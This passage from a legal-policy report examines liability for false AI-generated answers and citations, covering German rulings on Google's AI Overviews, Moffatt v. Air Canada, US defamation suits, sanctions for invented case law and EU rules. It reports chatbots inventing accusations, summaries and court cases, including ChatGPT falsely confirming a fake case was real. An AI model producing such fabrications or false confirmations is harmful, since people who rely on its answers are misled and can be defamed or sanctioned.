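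Developers should be responsible for most of the work of preventing invented links and unsupported statements, because one improvement in training reaches every customer and no customer can make it alone. Developers also know which pages the model opened and how a new version compares with the last, and they could share this information with deployers but often don't. But a developer doesn't know that a council's page list is out of date or that a chatbot's users are likely to take a refusal as final.

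Deployers know both. A council or a small charity lacks the expertise to repair a language model, but it is much better able to detect the model's errors. Checking a monthly sample takes one person a few days, and the council already employs people who know the benefit rules. A deployer can also stop using the chatbot for questions it gets wrong, which requires no technical skill. The deployer should therefore be responsible for the decision to offer a system to particular users, even when the fault began with the developer or the publisher. Where the developer is also the deployer, as Google is with AI Overviews, it can fix nearly everything in the table except the publishers' own pages.

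## Who is liable when a cited answer is false

Courts have so far dealt with false AI answers mainly through older rules on reputation, trade marks, negligence and lawyers' conduct. Who must pay damages or stop making the false statement depends on the kind of harm, the country, and whether the statement came from a source or from the model. The liable party is often not the one that could most easily have prevented the error.

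### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") to the name of the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24. On 20 January, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions, kept changing its name and ignored complaints. It included advice not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, another overview added the claim that the shop sent unexpected invoices after phone calls. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and didn't mention the shop or its publishers. The Munich regional court (Landgericht, or LG) recorded this in its judgment of 28 May 2026 in case 26 O 869/26, published in German as LG München I (2026).

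The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used to resubmit the complaint. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

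Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, according to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026). German courts require an ordinary search engine to act only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation, and Google argued that the complaint hadn't shown one. It also argued that the text had come from third-party websites and no longer appeared.

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, which made Google directly liable whether or not it was at fault. The AI had answered "Yes", arranged the material under its own headings and given advice, none of which a list of links does. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the overview connected the publishers with dubious companies, which none of the linked pages did. The court also saw less reason to protect overviews than search engines,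 because people need search engines to find their way around the internet but can manage without a summary above the results.

### Why the links did not protect Google

Google argued that the links showed users where the content came from, and that users knew they had to check AI answers. The court replied that the links couldn't show that the content was someone else's, because part of it appeared on none of the linked pages. It added that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if users could have disproved it with further research.

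LG München I compared the overview to a newspaper headline. German courts hold publishers liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, because some people read no further. The overview also made a complete statement and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link. The court's view of users fits the browsing data, in which people rarely clicked the links in Google's summaries.

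A company may also be liable when its system fairly reports a page that is wrong. Google submitted negative customer reviews to support some of the statements. The court held that reviews by unknown users don't prove the claims in them, and that Google had to prove factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation. It also held that Google had made these claims its own by rewording them.

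### What the ruling requires after a complaint

LG München I left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. Once someone complains, Google can't limit itself to obvious violations, because it can compare the overview with its sources without contacting the websites. The court found that Google hadn't made this comparison even after the publishers' complaints. A search for the shop's name in the cited article would have revealed the problem.

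The law firm Grünecker thinks this part of the judgment may matter more to search engines than the question of authorship. Under it, the outcome of a complaint depends on whether the cited pages support each disputed statement. A complaints process that only checks whether the answer is plainly illegal would miss the error in this case.

The court held that changing the answer wasn't enough, because the algorithms could produce the disputed statements again and Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to prevent this. Since each search can generate new text, a company that corrects an overview should also test differently worded searches and repeat them later.

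The court granted eight of the ten prohibitions the first publisher had requested, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and refused to limit them to Germany. It rejected one request because neither overview contained the statement. It rejected the other, about working with a debt collection agency, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers hadn't shown it to be false.

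This is a preliminary injunction. The publishers had to present a credible case but didn't have to prove it as fully as in a normal trial, and the court awarded no damages. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force from 28 May. A higher court could still overturn it, so for builders it is a serious warning but not settled law.

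### The Berlin ruling

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in case 52 O 62/26 eV. A perfume distributor had claimed that Google was infringing its trade marks and competing unfairly by naming its brands in AI Overviews and AI Mode. When users asked for "scent twins" of a branded perfume, the AI listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers.

LG Berlin II (2026) rejected both claims. A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the court found that Google was only summarising other websites. Google also wasn't a competitor of the distributor, because it runs a search engine and doesn't sell perfume. The sellers of imitations didn't pay Google for the links in the AI text, and the court treated the advertisements shown above that text as separate.

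| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | False statements damaged two publishers' reputations | AI texts named protected brands alongside imitations |
| Legal question | Is this Google's own statement? | Does Google use the brands to promote its own business? |
| How users see the text | As a complete answer | As a new format for search results |
| Who determines the content | Google, through its AI and algorithms | The websites, through what they have published |
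| Inaction after a complaint | Google failed to check the sources | Not part of the case |

The outcomes differed mostly because the legal claims were different. The perfume text could be Google's own statement and still not infringe a trade mark, because Google can write about a perfume without using the brand to sell anything. The facts also differed. The distributor wanted Google to stop naming the brands whatever the source, and SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that the perfume texts largely matched the search results. In Munich, the damaging connection appeared only in the overview.

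The claims don't fully explain the rulings, however. The Berlin court held that users don't expect Google to create its own content and that Google has no decisive influence on what the AI writes. The Munich court took nearly the opposite view on both points. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, considers the rulings compatible because both courts considered whether the text looks like a search result or like the company's own statement. Grünecker sees two markedly different views of a search engine's role. Still, the Berlin court's reasoning depends on the content coming from other websites, so it would be hard to apply to an accusation that the AI invented.

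In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno cites similar claims in two other German courts. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had invented. On 12 May 2026, a court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Vetrugno describes these rulings as converging, but doesn't mention Berlin, and that omission weakens the claim. The Hamm appeal may bring a more authoritative answer, though again under a different law.

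### A chatbot contradicted by its own link

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a false answer that linked to the correct policy. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on Air Canada's website with the actual policy, which didn't allow requests after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied after travelling, but Air Canada refused the request.

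Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct rule on the linked page. It also appeared to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. It said that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

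The decision against Air Canada isn't binding on other courts, but it shows that a company that deploys a chatbot can be liable for a false answer even when the cited page is accurate. The chatbot's developer wasn't a party to the case. Air Canada was liable because it had offered the answer to its own customer. Checking whether the linked page supported the answer would have caught the error, and Air Canada could have done this because both the page and the answer were its own.

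### American cases and the value of a warning

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, won the best-known American case. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. When Riehl tried again, it invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation.

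In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that Riehl couldn't reasonably have taken the summary as fact, because he had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, had reason to doubt the summary, and soon established that it was false. The court found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, since the company had warned users and worked to reduce errors. Walters had also suffered no loss and had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

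The Munich court might have decided the same facts differently, because it looked at how an average user would understand the text and didn't require fault. But the facts also differed, since Riehl was one sceptical reader who had seen several warnings, while the Munich court found no warning in the overview. A clear warning next to an answer may help a company in court, at least in the United States. A link is much weaker evidence that readers knew to doubt the answer, since it usually makes the answer look better supported.

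Google has tried to extend the argument about warnings to AI Overviews. In a brief of 12 January 2026 to a federal judge in Illinois, it argued that its disclaimers keep ordinary users from believing that the overviews convey facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the fact that people use the overviews to look up facts.

*Keene v. Google*, also before a federal court in Illinois, involves an alleged false citation. James Keene, whose life story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that an overview in May 2025 falsely stated that he was serving life in prison and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge let part of the suit proceed in September 2026 because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint on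 14 October, alleging that false overviews had continued into September 2026.

Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. In American law, complaints matter most for proving this, because a company can hardly know about a false statement that nobody has reported, but has more difficulty claiming ignorance after several complaints. Keene alleges that he complained repeatedly from May 2025 and that Google apologised privately.

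Robert Starbuck, an American activist, makes a similar argument. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his suit against Google (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*; Adams, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools invented accusations of serious crimes and the sources for them, and kept doing so after public posts in 2023 and 2024 and two letters to Google's lawyers in 2025. Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately described damage, any readers or actual malice. It doesn't contend that the accusations are true.

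At that stage the judge had to assume that Starbuck's factual claims were true, and Delaware sets a low bar for letting a case continue. Some of the evidence also looks weak. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements comes from Google's AI, and Google objects that Starbuck can't call the AI unreliable and then rely on its count. The ruling shows that such a case can proceed to the exchange of evidence, but not that Starbuck will win.

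*Wolf River v. Google* raises the question of unsupported citations most directly. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, and four of its officers sued over statements in AI Overviews that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, their complaint alleges that Google cited numerous sources, none of which contained the claim. The plaintiffs filed in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google then moved the case to federal court. That move concerned only which court should hear the case, so the case isn't yet a precedent on liability for either side, though the docket may show later rulings.

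### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. This is why a search engine can list a defamatory page without being treated as its publisher. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create or develop, and it is an open question whether an AI answer falls into that category.

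The case against Section 230 protection is strong when the model invented the claim, because nobody else provided it. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh and other speakers discuss why Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. When Google moved to dismiss Starbuck's suit, it didn't invoke Section 230, and it accepted for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. The omission doesn't settle whether Section 230 applies, because a company can have tactical reasons for leaving out a defence.

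A company has a stronger case for protection when its answer only repeats a page. If software copies a defamatory sentence word for word and links to it, the result resembles the extract under an ordinary search result. The case is weaker for a paraphrase, which becomes more the company's own as the model adds conclusions or combines pages. Exact quotation may therefore reduce a company's legal risk in the United States, even though the reader sees the same false claim.

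### When the user has a duty to check

Lawyers have to check what they file in court, unlike airline customers, who don't have to check a chatbot's answer against the page it links to. Under a rule much older than chatbots, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry.

In the standard example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. He penalized them partly because they had stood by the cases even after the court and their opponents couldn't find them.

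Lawyers have to check that a cited case contains the words quoted from it, not only that the case exists. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from court decisions were invented, although most of the decisions were real. England's High Court warned in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings or, in the most serious instances, a police investigation. In one of the two matters it considered, 18 of 45 cited cases didn't exist.

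Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and was growing by several a day. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, and some courts only issued a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. The database also misses inventions that nobody noticed.

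These sanctions place the whole duty on the person who files the document, even if a specialist legal tool supplied the invented case.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, the court can presume one. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

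The directive will probably do little for most people who receive a false answer, because it treats software, but not information, as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

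Courts have yet to decide how this distinction applies to a chatbot. Suppose a patient takes five times the correct dose of a blood pressure drug because a medical chatbot misread the page it cited. The company could argue that information harmed the patient, as in the horseradish case. The patient could reply that the newspaper only published the advice, whereas the software produced the error by failing at its intended task. The patient's argument seems stronger if the company sold the software for medical use.

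The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, and companies can't claim under it. Neither Moffatt's lost fare reduction nor the Munich publishers' claim would qualify. Starbuck alleges distress as well as damage to reputation, but the distress would count only if it amounted to a recognised medical condition.

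Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, which is usually the developer or a company that sells the system under its own name. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer can also be liable. A deployer can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the system, but not by merely using it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but gives injured people no right to compensation, so the Munich court didn't apply it to the publishers' claim. The court noted that the Act at most lets the publishers complain to a regulator, in addition to their rights under other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

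In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. Companies that make general-purpose models must document each model's abilities and limits for those who build on it. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Neither duty requires a cited page to support the statement it is cited for.

The Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for benefits. The council's chatbot in the earlier example might not count as high-risk if it only explains the rules, but it probably would if it assesses a resident's claim. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign trained people to oversee them, and must keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. Suppliers of components must agree in writing to give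 the provider the information it needs. Records like these could help a claimant prove a case under another law, since they may show what the model read and whether anyone checked the answer.

### How rarely the rules reach data providers

| Rule | Party it mainly reaches | Position of the data provider |
|---|---|---|
| German law on reputation, as applied in Munich | Google, as developer and deployer | Not liable for a statement it never made |
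| Negligent misrepresentation, as in Air Canada | Deployer | Not liable if its page is correct |
| US defamation law | Developer or deployer, if it was at fault | Can be liable for false statements of its own |
| Section 230 | Protects services that pass on others' content | Doesn't protect the author of a false page |
| Sanctions for invented cases | Lawyer or litigant | Not affected |
| EU product liability | Developer, as manufacturer | Possibly liable for a data feed built into the product |
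| AI Act | Developer and deployer, through regulators | Some duties for suppliers to high-risk systems |

In most of these disputes, the error did not come from the cited source. The law firm had warned about a different business, Air Canada's page gave the right rule, and Keene alleges that Wikipedia didn't contain the claim credited to it. LG München I used this point against Google, reasoning that the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites over an accusation those websites had never made, so nobody would be liable if Google weren't.

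Even when a source is false, its author may be an anonymous reviewer or a propaganda site that a claimant can't realistically sue. The product liability directive is a partial exception because it treats some digital services as components of a product, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. The supplier of a drug database built into a medical assistant could arguably be liable in the same way, but the operator of a website that the assistant merely finds through a search almost certainly couldn't be.

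Liability is harder to assign when the cited page is official but outdated, like the ministry's old page on the heating grant. The developer has a good defence, because its model reported the page correctly. The resident whom the council's chatbot misinformed might blame the ministry, but she would have to show that it owed her a duty to mark the page as outdated, which is difficult when it published the information for everyone. Under the reasoning in Air Canada, the council is the most likely defendant. It could argue that relying on an official page was reasonable care, but that argument is weaker once its own benefits staff have started using the new limit. The resident can bring a claim only if she learns that the answer was wrong.
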